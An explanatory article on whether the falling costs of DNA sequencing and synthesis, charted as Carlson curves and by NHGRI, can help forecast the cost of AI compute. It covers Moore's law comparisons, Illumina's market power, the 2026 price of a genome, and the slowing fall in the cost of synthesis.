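# Biotechnology cost curves as evidence for forecasting AI compute costs

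## Cost curves and why DNA is compared with computing

A cost curve plots the cost of one unit of a technology against time or against cumulative production, the total made so far. Economists and engineers draw cost curves for transistors, solar panels and batteries, and biologists have had them for DNA since about 2000. DNA needs two curves, one for sequencing and one for synthesis. In sequencing, or reading DNA, a machine works out the order of the chemical letters, called bases, along a molecule. In synthesis, or writing DNA, a laboratory builds a new molecule with the bases in a chosen order.

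DNA sequencing and computing have both become cheaper, and their costs often appear on one chart. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand, in *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, put the cost of sequencing one human genome, about three billion bases, at $95 million in September 2001 and $525 in May 2022. The cost of computing fell more slowly over those years.

That chart appeals to people forecasting the cost of artificial intelligence because it is a public record, two decades long, of another technology whose cost fell very fast. Training and running AI models takes enormous amounts of arithmetic, known as compute. Whether the sequencing record can help forecast the cost of compute depends on what the curves measure and which of several "costs of AI" is being forecast.

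### Reading a cost curve

Most published cost curves of this kind have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which each main gridline marks ten times the cost of the one below. On an ordinary axis, the genome record would be almost unreadable, because the first few years would fill the page and everything after 2009 would lie flat along the bottom, with $5,000 and $500 looking the same. A logarithmic axis gives equal ratios equal space, so a cost that falls by the same percentage every year makes a straight line, and a faster fall makes a steeper one. A lasting bend in the line, which forecasters call a structural break, means that the rate has changed.

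Yearly percentage falls in cost are easier to grasp as halving times. The blog IP Carrier (2025) cites a Stanford University estimate that the cost of AI hardware falls by 30% a year. At that rate, hardware that costs $100 today would cost $70 in one year and $49 in two. For a yearly fall of *r*, the halving time in years is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *r*), which gives 1.94 years for a 30% fall.

Very different falls in cost can also look alike when they are given as percentages close to 100. Robeco's *Economic AI*, an investment newsletter, gives a fall of more than 99% both for DNA sequencing between 2003 and 2013 and for the price of a given computing speed on Nvidia's chips over ten years. A 99% fall is a factor of 100, but the cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of nearly 7,900 between October 2003 and October 2013. On a logarithmic chart with a gridline at each power of ten, the sequencing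 line drops almost four gridlines, while a 99% fall drops two.

A cost forecast depends on what the forecaster thinks drives the cost down. The simpler of the two standard models, the time-trend model, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage each year, regardless of how much is produced. The learning-curve model, also known as Wright's law, assumes that cost falls by a constant percentage, called the learning rate, each time cumulative production doubles. With a learning rate of 20%, a product that costs $100 when the industry has made a thousand units will cost $80 at two thousand and $64 at four thousand, whether that takes a year or a decade. The choice of model matters most in a boom. If a forecaster expects a surge in orders for AI chips, the learning-curve model gives a faster fall in cost, while the time-trend forecast stays the same.

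The best-known sequencing curve shows cost, which is what a producer spends, rather than price, which is what a buyer pays. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) compiles it from the accounts of the sequencing centres it funds. The curve includes labour, chemicals, overheads, initial data processing and machines written off over three years, but not later data analysis or work to improve the technology.

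The usual synthesis curve shows prices, which can differ from production costs. Carlson (2022), by the researcher who has tracked DNA costs for longest, reports that the price per base has often been below the cost of making it. Some firms sold DNA at a loss to win other business, and others went bankrupt. Carlson therefore expects the price to rise occasionally, when sellers can no longer afford the losses or when competitors disappear. Such a rise would not be evidence that the chemistry had got worse. AI prices are ambiguous in the same way, since the hourly rent of a chip and the fee for using a model can both change with shortages, competition or a supplier's willingness to lose money.

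### Three things called the cost of AI

The price of compute is what a buyer pays for a given amount of arithmetic, measured in FLOP (single operations on decimal numbers). Analysts usually quote either price-performance, which is the computing speed a dollar of hardware buys after adjusting for inflation, or the rental price, which is the hourly charge for one AI chip in a data centre. Stanford's 30% a year is one such estimate, and prices have tended to fall over the long run.

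A frontier training run is the final training of one of the most compute-intensive models of its time. Its compute cost is the number of FLOP multiplied by the price per FLOP, so the cost can rise while compute gets cheaper. If the price per FLOP falls by 30% in a year and a developer uses four times as many FLOP for its next model, the new compute cost is 4 × 0.7, or 2.8 times the old one. At that rate of price decline, the cost falls only if the developer's compute use grows by less than about 43% a year. Leading developers have increased their compute use much faster than that, and frontier training runs have become more expensive.

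Fixed-capability cost is the cost of reaching a stated level of AI performance on any hardware or software. It falls much faster than the price of compute because better software and better chips both reduce it. The research group Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of matching a past result had dropped on six benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). The rate of decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Matching the model GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions became 40 times cheaper each year. The steepest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was unsure whether they would last.

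According to Stanford figures that IP Carrier relays, the price of matching GPT-3.5 on a general-knowledge test fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The source describes this as a 280-fold fall in about 18 months, but the two dates are 23 months apart. The fall is roughly 19-fold a year over 23 months and roughly 43-fold a year over 18 months, so using the shorter period more than doubles the annual rate that a forecaster would extend.

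Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the recent progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. A company can therefore truthfully say that AI has become ten times cheaper while it raises money for its most expensive training run yet.

### How DNA came to be measured against Moore's law

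Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, estimated the doubling time at one year in 1965 and revised it to two years in 1975.

Rob Carlson began comparing DNA with computing in the summer of 2000, at the Molecular Sciences Institute in Berkeley, while writing an essay on biotechnology in 2050. Data were scarce, so he phoned people to ask how much time and effort they put into sequencing, and searched journal articles and technical notes for figures on instrument performance. A reviewer of the resulting paper, published in 2003, was "unaware of any data suggesting that sequencing is improving exponentially", and the paper was the first to collect such data.

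Carlson compared the number of DNA bases a person could read or write per day, a measure of productivity, with the number of transistors per chip, which Moore's law describes. He reasoned that more transistors let people get more done, so Moore's law is a rough proxy for productivity in general. He charted cost separately.

The plots soon became known as "Carlson curves", though sources differ on who coined the name. The historian Joseph November (2018), in *More than Moore's Mores*, credits *The Economist*, which in 2006 ran a passage likening the graphs to a biological Moore's law (reposted in Emergic's *Synthetic Biology*, 2006). But Carlson (2005), in *"Carlson Curves" and Synthetic Biology*, had already attributed the name to Oliver Morton, a journalist who wrote about synthetic biology for *Wired*.

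NHGRI's chart of genome sequencing costs is the one most people have seen, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio call it iconic in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. It shows the measured costs beside a straight line for Moore's law, which NHGRI labels hypothetical and which contains no data about computers. The line starts at the cost of a genome in September 2001 and falls by half about every two years, reaching $78,229 by May 2022. NHGRI added it because people regard technologies that keep up with Moore's law as doing exceedingly well.

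Many writers take Moore's law to mean a doubling every 18 months, which over twenty years produces a cost line about ten times lower than NHGRI's. The cost of sequencing would still end below that line, but the size of the gap depends partly on which doubling period is chosen.

The sequencing and Moore's law curves also measure different things. NHGRI's cost per genome is the cost of reading a human genome to a certain standard, whatever machines the centres use. The nearest equivalent in AI is fixed-capability cost. Moore's law tracks the number of components on a chip, which is closer to the price of a unit of compute. This difference may be part of the reason sequencing looks so good on the chart.

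None of this troubled the chart's promoters, who were not using it to forecast. In November's account, Congress and the public wanted medical results from genomics, and those were many years off. Falling costs gave the field something to celebrate in the meantime, and Americans already knew exponential improvement from their own computers. "We have put Moore's law to shame," Alan Guttmacher, a leading figure in genomics, told a 2009 meeting of health educators. November regards sequencing costs and Moore's law as almost wholly different phenomena, and adds that sequencing depends on faster computers, so the comparison partly measures computing against itself.

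### Who argues from DNA to computing

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has made the inference from DNA sequencing to computing most openly. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. This measure doubled every three years before 1950 and every year by the time he was writing. He argued that technology is an evolutionary process in which each generation of tools helps to build the next, so its returns grow exponentially. He cited DNA sequencing, communications and miniaturisation as further evidence for this general law. If growth in computing is one example of a pervasive pattern, he wrote, then "we can confidently predict its continuation". He also predicted that $1,000 would buy the calculating power of a human brain by around 2023.

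This argument depends little on sequencing, although Kurzweil's main example was the Human Genome Project, which finished slightly ahead of schedule after critics had said it would take thousands of years. According to publicity for a later book, Kurzweil cited more than forty graphs of exponential progress in *The Singularity Is Near*, and the argument would be much the same without the DNA graph. Examples of technologies that kept improving also cannot show how often such trends fail, unless whoever collected them looked for failures too.

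According to Kurzweil's own theory, any single method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-shaped path and flattens out, and exponential growth continues only because a new method takes over. Even if this is right, the theory doesn't predict when the next method will take over, which a forecaster needs to know to estimate the price of AI chips five years from now.

Kurzweil (2006) predicted the cost of computing in 2010 and of sequencing a base pair in 2012, and said each figure was "likely to be correct" because the trends were so smooth. Within two years, sequencing costs fell sharply below their earlier trend when sequencing centres switched to a new type of machine.

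Carlson, whose data started the comparison, has warned against this use of it for two decades. In the 2005 post, Carlson denied trying to propose a Moore's law for biology and described the plots as a way to convey changing productivity in the laboratory. Carlson (2006), in *Bedroom Biology in The Economist*, called quantitative prediction of biological technologies "a questionable thing to do". The reason is that Moore's law was a plan. Chip factories cost billions, lenders wanted to see a schedule, and Intel set one and kept to it. Nobody set such a schedule for sequencing, where companies with different technologies raced one another. Carlson therefore wrote in another post that Moore's law "doesn't tell you anything about any other technology", and later explained in *On DNA and Transistors* how differently the two markets work. If that is right, it is hard to see why biotechnology cost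 curves would be evidence about the cost of computing.

A few writers have drawn narrower lessons. Koomey, in *NY Times.com article yesterday on the deluge of data from DNA sequencing*, cited an 800-fold fall in sequencing costs over four years as a reminder that the cost of computation depends on clever design as well as on Moore's law. Discover magazine ran an argument against Kurzweil that sequencing had improved faster than Moore's law for years but had produced almost no new drugs, so lower costs alone do not transform anything. That is a fair criticism of the Singularity, Kurzweil's predicted moment of incomprehensibly fast progress, but it has no bearing on what compute will cost.

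Few others seem to have made the inference explicitly. Writers on AI prices mostly compare them with earlier trends in computing. Willison (2025) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comparing a tenfold yearly fall in the cost of a given level of AI with Moore's law. The investor Guido Appenzeller (2024) used the PC revolution and the growth of internet bandwidth as comparisons. Robeco's newsletter mentions DNA, but only as another example of something that became cheap.

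The work closest to a careful argument from DNA is a survey of many technologies. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 37 technological trends to judge how likely abrupt progress in AI might be. It found ten clear jumps, each equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Grace's question was about capabilities, not the cost of compute, but the method of counting breaks in a trend also suits cost curves.

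## How the cost of reading DNA fell

Between September 2001 and May 2022, the cost of sequencing a human genome at NHGRI-funded centres fell by a factor of about 181,000. That is an average fall of 44% a year, but the fall came in bursts, and for more than half of the period it was slower on average than Moore's law.

The table below divides the cost record into phases. The costs come from *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions*, and each yearly rate is calculated from the first and last cost in its row.

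| Period | Cost per genome | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million to $7.15 million | 35% | 20 months |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.15 million to $7,743 | 82% | 5 months |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 to $4,211 | 16% | 4 years |
| April to July 2015 | $4,211 to $1,363 | 68% in one quarter | – |
| July 2015 to May 2022 | $1,363 to $525 | 13% | 5 years |

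Choosing where a phase starts and ends takes judgement because the quarterly figures fluctuate. For example, the cost rose from $1,134 in August 2017 to $1,844 three months later. If the last phase ended in May 2021, when the cost was $454, its yearly fall would be 17% instead of 13%.

Wetterstrand and LoTempio print a second copy of the table in the same book, but its entries are misaligned after October 2015. It gives $4,046 for May 2016 instead of the correct $1,176. Their own cost per million bases for that month, $0.013, works out to about $1,170 per genome.

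### The Sanger years, 2001 to 2007

From the 1970s to the mid-2000s, almost all sequencing used a method that the biochemist Frederick Sanger invented. The laboratory copies a stretch of DNA while adding a few altered bases that halt the copying wherever they land. This produces fragments of every length, each with a dye that shows its last base. An electric field then pulls the fragments through a very thin tube, shortest first, and a detector reads the colours as they pass. Each tube reads one stretch of 500 to 600 bases at a time, and every stretch needs its own preparation.

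Costs fell by 35% a year in this phase without any change in the basic chemistry. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* attributes the fall to machines that used tubes instead of flat slabs of gel, better sample preparation, more sparing use of chemicals and economies of scale. To gain scale, NHGRI concentrated its funding on fewer sequencing centres, going from twelve in 2000 to three from 2008 to 2015.

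These gains were running out. The cost fell by 41% a year up to October 2004 and by 27% a year over the next three years, slightly slower than the 29% a year of NHGRI's Moore's law line. The data up to October 2007 showed no sign of the much faster fall that followed, and a trend line drawn then would have overestimated the cost by a factor of more than a hundred within four years.

### The collapse after 2007

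In the mid-2000s, NHGRI's centres began to install three new kinds of machine: Roche's 454, Applied Biosystems' SOLiD, and Solexa, which Illumina bought. All three eliminated the separate tubes. To use a Solexa machine, the laboratory breaks the DNA into short pieces, fixes millions of them to a glass surface and copies each piece in place, forming a cluster bright enough for a camera to see. The machine washes one batch of chemicals over the whole surface so that every cluster gains one base, photographs the surface to record which base each cluster gained, and repeats the cycle for the next base.

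With Sanger's method, reading twice as much DNA takes roughly twice as many reactions. A parallel machine uses roughly the same chemicals and machine time whether its surface holds ten million clusters of DNA or a hundred million, so the cost per base falls whenever engineers pack the clusters more closely. Parallel machines were also much newer than Sanger's method, so engineers still had many easy improvements to make.

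NHGRI's two measures of cost diverged at this point because the new machines read only 75 to 150 bases at a time. Short reads are hard to put in order, so a laboratory has to read each part of the genome more times. NHGRI assumes that a usable genome requires reading each base an average of 6 times with Sanger machines and 30 times with Illumina or SOLiD machines. This average is called coverage. To get the cost per genome, NHGRI multiplies the cost per megabase (a million bases) by 3,000, the approximate number of megabases in a human genome, and then by the coverage.

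The cost per megabase fell by a factor of about 26 between October 2007 and April 2008, from $397.09 to $15.03. The cost per genome fell by a factor of only about 5, from the $7.15 million in the table to $1.35 million, because the coverage used in the calculation rose from 6-fold to 30-fold. Over the whole record, the cost per megabase fell by a factor of about 900,000, five times the factor for the cost per genome. Both measures come from NHGRI, so the size of the reported decline depends on which one is used.

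Short reads were usable only because the Human Genome Project had already produced a reference genome to align them to. The cost of the cheap genomes of 2008 leaves out that earlier spending. Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that the "$1,000 genome" is a $1,000 alignment. Sequencing a species for the first time, with no reference to compare it to, costs more.

The break looks sudden partly because NHGRI counted only Sanger sequencing up to October 2007 and only the newer machines from January 2008. In practice the change was more gradual, as the centres had been reporting which machines they owned since 2005. But the change in counting cannot explain why the decline continued for four years. The cost per genome fell by 95% in the year to October 2008, then by 79%, 59% and 73% in the following three years.

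A surge of public money did not drive the fall either. NHGRI's sequencing budget shrank from about $124 million in 2007 to $110 million in 2011, while the cumulative output of its centres grew about 870-fold. Output could grow that much on a smaller budget only because each base had become so much cheaper. This matters for any model that treats production as the cause of falling cost, because here falling cost seems to have caused much of the growth in production.

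### The slowdown of the 2010s

The rapid fall in cost ended almost as suddenly as it began. Sequencing a genome cost $5,901 in April 2012 and $5,731 in October 2014, a drop of 3% in two and a half years, even though the industry was large and well funded.

The only big drop after that came in mid-2015, with the HiSeq X Ten, a group of Illumina machines. Wetterstrand and LoTempio write that its chemistry was largely unchanged and that the gain came from running many instruments in parallel. The cost fell by two-thirds in one quarter and then resumed its slow decline, even though Illumina soon replaced the HiSeq X with the newer NovaSeq series.

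Part of the explanation is that replacing Sanger machines with parallel ones brought an enormous gain that could happen only once. Later gains had to come from improving a method that everyone already used.

A second reason the total cost became harder to cut is probably that labour, overheads and sample preparation made up more of it as the chemicals became cheaper. Packing clusters more closely does little to reduce the time a technician spends on each sample.

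### Whether Illumina kept prices up

A third explanation is that Illumina had few rivals and so had little reason to pass its savings on to customers. Its machines soon did most of the sequencing at NHGRI's centres, which stopped reporting figures for 454 and SOLiD at the start of 2013.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made this case in late 2019, when it tried to stop Illumina from buying a smaller competitor, Pacific Biosciences (PacBio), for $1.2 billion. The FTC's *In the Matter of Illumina, Incorporated* alleged that Illumina had held more than 80% of the US market for modern sequencing machines since at least 2013 and more than 90% since 2015. It also alleged that Illumina had raised its prices profitably without driving customers to other suppliers, and that only one new company had entered the US market and stayed there since 2013. The FTC further alleged that Illumina had considered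 discounts in 2018, as PacBio's technology improved, and had then looked into buying the company instead. The two companies abandoned the deal on 2 January 2020, according to the FTC, so the allegations never went to a full trial.

Illumina's accounts are consistent with market power. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making what it sells, was 67.1% in 2024 and 66.1% in 2025, according to its *Fourth quarter 2025 results* (2026). At the 2025 margin, a product that sells for $100 costs about $34 to make, so selling at that cost would cut prices by about two-thirds.

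A factor of three is too small to explain the slowdown. If the cost of a genome had kept falling after October 2011 at the Sanger-era rate of 35% a year, it would have reached about $86 in May 2022. The actual cost was six times higher. Chemicals and machines are also only part of NHGRI's bill, and Illumina could not have sold at cost for long, because it has to pay for research. It spent $967 million on research and development in 2025, and its operating margin after that spending was 18.6%. A constant high margin also raises a cost curve without changing its slope. To turn an 82% yearly fall into a 16% one, Illumina would have had to widen its margin every year, and a margin can't exceed 100%. The same limit applies to Nvidia's margins on AI chips.

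The timing also fits this explanation poorly. The FTC dated Illumina's monopoly power to 2009 or earlier, yet the cost of a genome fell ninefold between October 2009 and October 2011. The 2015 drop came in the year Illumina's market share passed 90%.

Another test is whether prices collapsed once a rival could undercut Illumina, as they should have if it had been holding back large savings. Ultima Genomics, a Californian company with almost $600 million in funding, came out of secrecy in May 2022 and announced that the $100 genome had arrived, the trade magazine GEN reported. Its machine, the UG 100, spreads the DNA over an open silicon wafer, the kind of disc used to make computer chips, and spins the wafer under fixed cameras. In February 2025, Ultima cut its price by 20%, to $0.24 per million reads, for an $80 genome (Ultima Genomics, 2025). In October 2026, it announced a $60 genome (Ultima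 Genomics, 2026).

The newcomer entered well below the prevailing price and then cut its own price by about 11% a year. From February 2025 to October 2026 the rate was 16%. These rates are close to the 13% a year at which NHGRI's costs had been falling while Illumina dominated the market. The newcomer had every reason to take customers from Illumina, and it used a different machine and different chemistry.

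Illumina's own prices seem to be falling at a similar rate. Webull's *Illumina (ILMN) Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that the output of connected machines in Illumina's middle and upper range grew by more than 30% in a year. Illumina (2026) reports that revenue grew by 8.1% over the same year, excluding currency movements, acquisitions and China. Dividing revenue by output suggests that Illumina's revenue per base fell by about 17%. The estimate is rough because the revenue includes products other than sequencing and the output excludes some machines.

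Yet Illumina kept its margin despite competition. Its adjusted gross margin was 68.2% in that quarter, the same as for 2025 and slightly below the 68.6% for 2024. Customers were paying less per base, so Illumina's own cost per base must have been falling about as fast as its price.

Prices also vary between customers of the same supplier. According to the transcript, Illumina's newest machines, the NovaSeq X series, handle 83% of its customers' sequencing volume but bring in 59% of the revenue. Customers on the older machines therefore pay about 3.4 times as much per base, probably in part because they run smaller jobs.

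Illumina may still have kept prices high. A newcomer only has to charge less than the market leader, so Ultima's price may reflect Illumina's price more than Ultima's own costs. Patents may matter more than margins, because they can keep a cheaper machine off the market. According to the FTC, the Chinese company BGI sold sequencers abroad but stayed out of the United States because Illumina claimed that they infringed its patents.

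Illumina is now in a similar fight with Element Biosciences, a lower-cost rival that three former Illumina employees founded in 2017. Illumina sued Element over five patents in May 2025, according to ip fray's *Munich court finds Illumina infringes Element sequencing patent*. Element sued Illumina in September, accusing it of monopolising the market and driving up prices (Reuters, *Illumina sued by rival Element over gene sequencing technology*, 2025). In December, Illumina took the dispute to Europe's Unified Patent Court (Klos, *Illumina and Powell Gilbert in love with Lisbon*, 2026).

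The Munich court ruled for Element Biosciences in 2026 and ordered an injunction and a product recall. Element says it can enforce the judgment once it posts security, Illumina may appeal, and its own US antitrust claims are still pending. Whoever wins, the cost of such lawsuits can delay cheaper machines or discourage companies from building them, and this effect would not appear in any company's profit margin.

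Illumina's market position probably kept prices higher than they would have been in a competitive market, perhaps by a factor of two, and may have delayed some improvements. Most of the slowdown has another cause, because prices have continued to fall only slowly since rivals arrived.

### What a genome costs in 2026

Prices quoted in 2026 for sequencing one human genome range from $60 to $599, mostly because they cover different things.

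UMGC, the University of Minnesota's genomics centre, owns an Ultima machine and sells sequencing on it. Roche (2026) launched its Axelios 1 sequencer on 29 June. It had already revealed the price of a run at an industry conference, where the blog Omics! Omics! (2026) compared it with Element's price. Human Longevity (2026) began selling genome sequencing to the public in August.

| Seller | Price per genome | What the price covers |
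|---|---|---|
| Ultima | $60 | Sequencing chemicals only, at 30-fold coverage, according to UMGC |
| Element | $100 | A promised price |
| UMGC, outside customers | about $102 to $123 | Sequencing as a service, without preparing the samples |
| Roche | $150 | The consumables for a $2,400 run, shared between 16 genomes, according to Omics! Omics! |
| Human Longevity | $599 | A clinical-grade genome, sold to the public |

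The UMGC figure has to be calculated because the centre charges by the wafer. Ultima's 2025 prices, $0.24 per million reads and $80 per genome, imply about 333 million reads per genome, so a full wafer of 10 to 12 billion reads holds 30 to 36 genomes. UMGC's lowest rate for outside customers is $3,688 per wafer. Half a wafer costs $2,425, or $135 to $162 per genome, so customers with few samples pay more per genome.

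The price of the chemicals also excludes the cost of the machine. The larger of Ultima's two current models costs $1.25 million and can process 30 wafers a week, according to Omics! Omics!'s *Ultima Genomics Solaris 2.0* (2026). If a laboratory spreads that price over three years, as NHGRI does, and runs the machine continuously at 30 genomes per wafer, the machine adds about $9 to the cost of each genome. For a laboratory that sequences 3,000 genomes a year, it adds about $139, more than twice the cost of the chemicals, so only buyers with tens of thousands of samples can get close to $60 a genome.

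At the other end of the range, chemicals now account for little of the price. If a company paid $60 for chemicals and charged $599, halving the cost of the chemicals would let it cut its price by only 5%. Further progress in sequencing technology will therefore lower prices only slightly for some buyers.

Cheap genomes also differ in quality. Illumina (2025) reported that Ultima's UG 100 made 6 times as many single-base errors as a NovaSeq X, and 22 times as many errors where bases were added or missing. Illumina also objected that Ultima measures its accuracy on a version of the genome that leaves out the 4.2% where it performs worst. Illumina makes the NovaSeq X, so it has an interest in the result, but its objection shows how a seller can lower the price per genome by changing what counts as a genome.

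Ultima's latest gains come from the same source as those of 2008. Its new chemistry uses smaller beads to hold the DNA, so a wafer of the same size yields up to 20 billion reads instead of 10 to 12 billion. It also removes the need for a large second machine that laboratories used to copy the DNA.

### What NHGRI counts, and where its series ends

NHGRI's last figure, $525 in May 2022, is near the top of this range because it covers far more than chemicals. NHGRI also tries to add back any subsidies that a centre received for buying equipment. But the figure does not include quality control, the management of individual projects or computing equipment.

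For most of the record, the cost per genome is a hypothetical figure. Until 2009, the centres mostly sequenced other organisms, such as chickens, chimpanzees, honeybees and microbes, and NHGRI calculated what a human genome would have cost at the same price per megabase. Real projects could cost more. NHGRI's estimate for a human-sized genome in October 2005 was $13.8 million, but the dog genome, which is of similar size and came out that year, cost about $30 million because the work had begun when prices were higher.

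Wetterstrand and LoTempio report that NHGRI's early cost figures included the development of new technology and software, and that NHGRI narrowed the definition to production costs in the period that began in 2004. The cost per genome halved between October 2003 and April 2004, by far the steepest six-month drop of the Sanger years, and some of that drop may come from the new definition.

The last two points on the chart are based on very little sequencing. Wetterstrand and LoTempio also list the centres' cumulative output, so each quarter's output can be calculated. The centres produced enough data for about 18,000 genomes in the quarter to November 2019, but only about 23 in each of the last two quarters. Those two quarters have exactly the same output and the same cost, $525, which suggests that one small report was split in two. The estimate of a 13% yearly fall since 2015 therefore depends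 on a final cost that a few samples could have changed.

As of November 2026, Our World in Data's *Cost per billion pairs of DNA sequencing*, which reproduces NHGRI's data without adjusting for inflation, still ended in 2022. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single curve will ever replace NHGRI's series. NHGRI now spreads its funding across many research groups, and laboratories choose between machines whose results aren't interchangeable. Some machines read short stretches of DNA cheaply, while others cost more but read long stretches, which make it easier to assemble a genome from scratch.

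Updating the chart requires using sellers' prices. Carlson's 2025 update, *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025), takes its latest sequencing figures from the UG 100, which he says can sequence more than 30,000 genomes a year. Carlson's own chart has always shown prices, so using sellers' prices causes little problem there.

Adding Ultima's prices to the end of NHGRI's cost series would greatly exaggerate the recent decline. In May 2022, NHGRI's figure for a genome was $525 and Ultima's was $100, almost entirely because the two figures covered different things. Going from NHGRI's $525 to Ultima's $60 in October 2026 would suggest a decline of 39% a year, a return to the pace of the Sanger era, but Ultima's own prices fell by 11% a year over the same period.

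## How the cost of writing DNA slowed

The cost of DNA synthesis never dropped suddenly the way the cost of sequencing did after 2007. Most synthetic DNA still comes from a chemical method that companies first sold in 1983, according to the *DNA Data Storage Technology Review* (2025), a survey by the data-storage industry body SNIA. The price of that DNA fell quickly until the mid-2000s and has mostly fallen slowly since.

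### How a laboratory builds a gene

A DNA synthesiser makes short single strands called oligonucleotides, or oligos. It anchors the first base to a solid support and adds the others one at a time. Each new base carries a chemical group that stops a second one from attaching behind it. The machine washes away the surplus bases, strips off the blocking group with acid and adds the next base. Each round takes about four to ten minutes, according to *Directed assembly of single-stranded DNA fragments for data storage* (2025).

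In each round some strands fail to gain their base, and the losses compound. If a fraction *w* of the strands succeeds in each round, *w*^(*N* − 1) of them reach the full length of *N* bases. Sherstyuk and Dovydenko (2026) calculate in *Synthetic Errors During Solid-Phase Phosphoramidite Synthesis of Oligonucleotides* that about 89% of strands reach 25 bases when *w* is 99.5%. By the same formula, 37% reach 200 bases, or 14% if *w* is 99%. Strands that lack a single base are hard to separate from complete ones, and strands are usually limited to about 200 bases.

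Gene-length DNA runs to a thousand bases or more, so laboratories build it by joining oligos of about 40 to 150 bases end to end. Neighbouring oligos pair through matching sequences at their ends, but ends that resemble each other can pair wrongly. An oligo with a missing base also carries that error into the gene, where it garbles the code that follows. Groups that built genes this way found that only about 5 to 60% of the products were perfect, according to *A systematic comparison of error correction enzymes by next-generation sequencing*. Laboratories therefore have to copy individual molecules, sequence the copies and keep a correct one, which adds labour.

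The oligos are made on columns or arrays. A column makes many copies of a single sequence, which a laboratory can handle separately from other sequences. An array grows up to a million different sequences on one surface, using light or electric charge to control which base goes where. Array oligos usually come off as a mixture, with fewer copies of each sequence and generally more errors, but their price per base is far lower.

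### Two price series and an odd drop

Carlson's 2022 post includes prices for column oligos from 1995 and for genes from 1999. Each rate below is calculated from the first and last price in its row.

| Product | Period | Price per base | Fall per year | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column oligos | 1995 to 2006 | $0.75 to $0.10 | 17% | 3.8 years |
| Column oligos | 2006 to 2017 | $0.10 to $0.05 | 6% | 11 years |
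| Genes | 1999 to 2007 | $25 to $0.50 | 39% | 17 months |
| Genes | 2007 to 2014 | $0.50 to $0.15 | 16% | 4 years |
| Genes | 2014 to 2017 | $0.15 to $0.02 | 49% | 1 year |

The fall in the oligo price slowed gradually, from 21% a year between 2000 and 2003 to 13% a year over the next three years. After 2012, the price changed by only one cent. The fall in gene prices slowed more abruptly. They halved between 2006 and 2007, then fell by another 22% over the next two years.

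The narrowing gap between gene and oligo prices probably explains much of why gene prices began to fall more slowly. Around 2000, a base in a gene cost about 80 times as much as a base in an oligo, so nearly all of the price came from assembly and checking. By 2014 it cost only 2.5 times as much, which left much less room for further cuts because a gene made from column oligos could not get much cheaper than the oligos.

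After 2014, gene prices fell sharply, to below the price of column oligos. Sellers must either have switched to array oligos or sold at a loss. In the 2025 update on his blog, synthesis.cc, Carlson wrote that makers can now readily assemble genes from array oligos, so the switch is plausible.

The last two gene prices look too low to represent what most customers paid. In March 2016, Carlson estimated that gene prices were falling by only about 5% a year and knew nobody outside academia who paid as little as $0.07 a base, yet his later table lists $0.03 for that year. A few large buyers may account for the difference. Ginkgo, a company that engineers microbes, had a deal to buy 100 million bases from the manufacturer Twist Bioscience, which Ginkgo said was equal to 10% of the world gene market in 2015.

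Current prices are no lower. BioBricks' *The research synthesis price index* (2026), which copies prices from sellers' web pages, lists four companies advertising genes at $0.07 to $0.15 per base pair in August 2026. A base pair has one base on each strand, so Carlson halves such prices to get a price per base. By that method, the cheapest offer is $0.035 a base, which is above his figure for 2017.

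Comparing prices within one company avoids some of these problems. GenScript reported an average price of $0.34 per base pair in 2014 and advertised $0.15 in August 2026, a fall of about 7% a year. The actual decline was probably slower, since an advertised entry price is usually below the average that customers pay.

### What the price record leaves out

Sellers often price DNA below cost, so some of the recorded fall in price may come from their losses rather than from better chemistry. According to Carlson, some companies accept these losses because the extra volume gives them the scale they need for their own projects. Most companies that once sold synthesis as a service no longer exist.

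Array prices are much harder to pin down than column prices. Carlson's 2025 update gives a hundredfold range, from $0.00001 to $0.001 per base. He gave the same range eight years earlier in *Guesstimating the Size of the Global Array Synthesis Market*, taking it from a 2014 review by Kosuri and Church that described costs rather than prices. So nobody seems to have published a better figure in more than a decade.

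This gap matters because arrays make almost all the bases. By Carlson's 2017 estimate, the industry made about 5 trillion bases a year on arrays and 30 billion on columns, so the column series, which has the better data, covers less than 1% of the total. His array estimate would be ten times higher if the average price were at the bottom of the range. Even the column volumes are uncertain. In two posts, he converted the same $241 million of 2014 oligo sales into 4.8 billion and 24 billion bases because he assumed different prices.

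Progress on arrays may have been fast, though a price series for columns would not show it. SNIA cites a roadmap in which the US research agency IARPA expected arrays to grow from about 1 million synthesis spots in 2018 to 100 million in 2022, and Twist reported a chip with roughly that many spots that year.

Carlson's productivity series for DNA synthesis ends in 2007, at 2.5 million bases per person per day, because the remaining suppliers run private machines whose performance outsiders cannot measure. As of 2025, he had found no new instruments or relevant performance figures since 2008, although he was sure the private machines had improved a great deal.

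### Why a finished design needs no more DNA

Carlson's first explanation for the slowdown was the cost of production. In a 2014 post, *Time for New DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Cost Curves*, he wrote that labour, rent and other overheads had come to make up more of an oligo's cost than materials, so most oligos cost the same to make whatever their length. He expected costs to fall little further unless someone automated the labour or replaced the chemistry.

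His broader explanation is about demand, and it starts with transistors. Customers want each new phone or computer to do more, which requires more transistors. For decades, the number of transistors sold rose faster than the cost of each one fell, so the industry's revenue grew and supported factories that cost billions of dollars each.

A company that uses engineered cells to make a drug needs a lot of synthetic DNA while it tests designs. Once it has put its chosen design into the cells, the cells copy the DNA every time they divide, so the company can sell a thousand times as much of the drug without buying more synthetic DNA.

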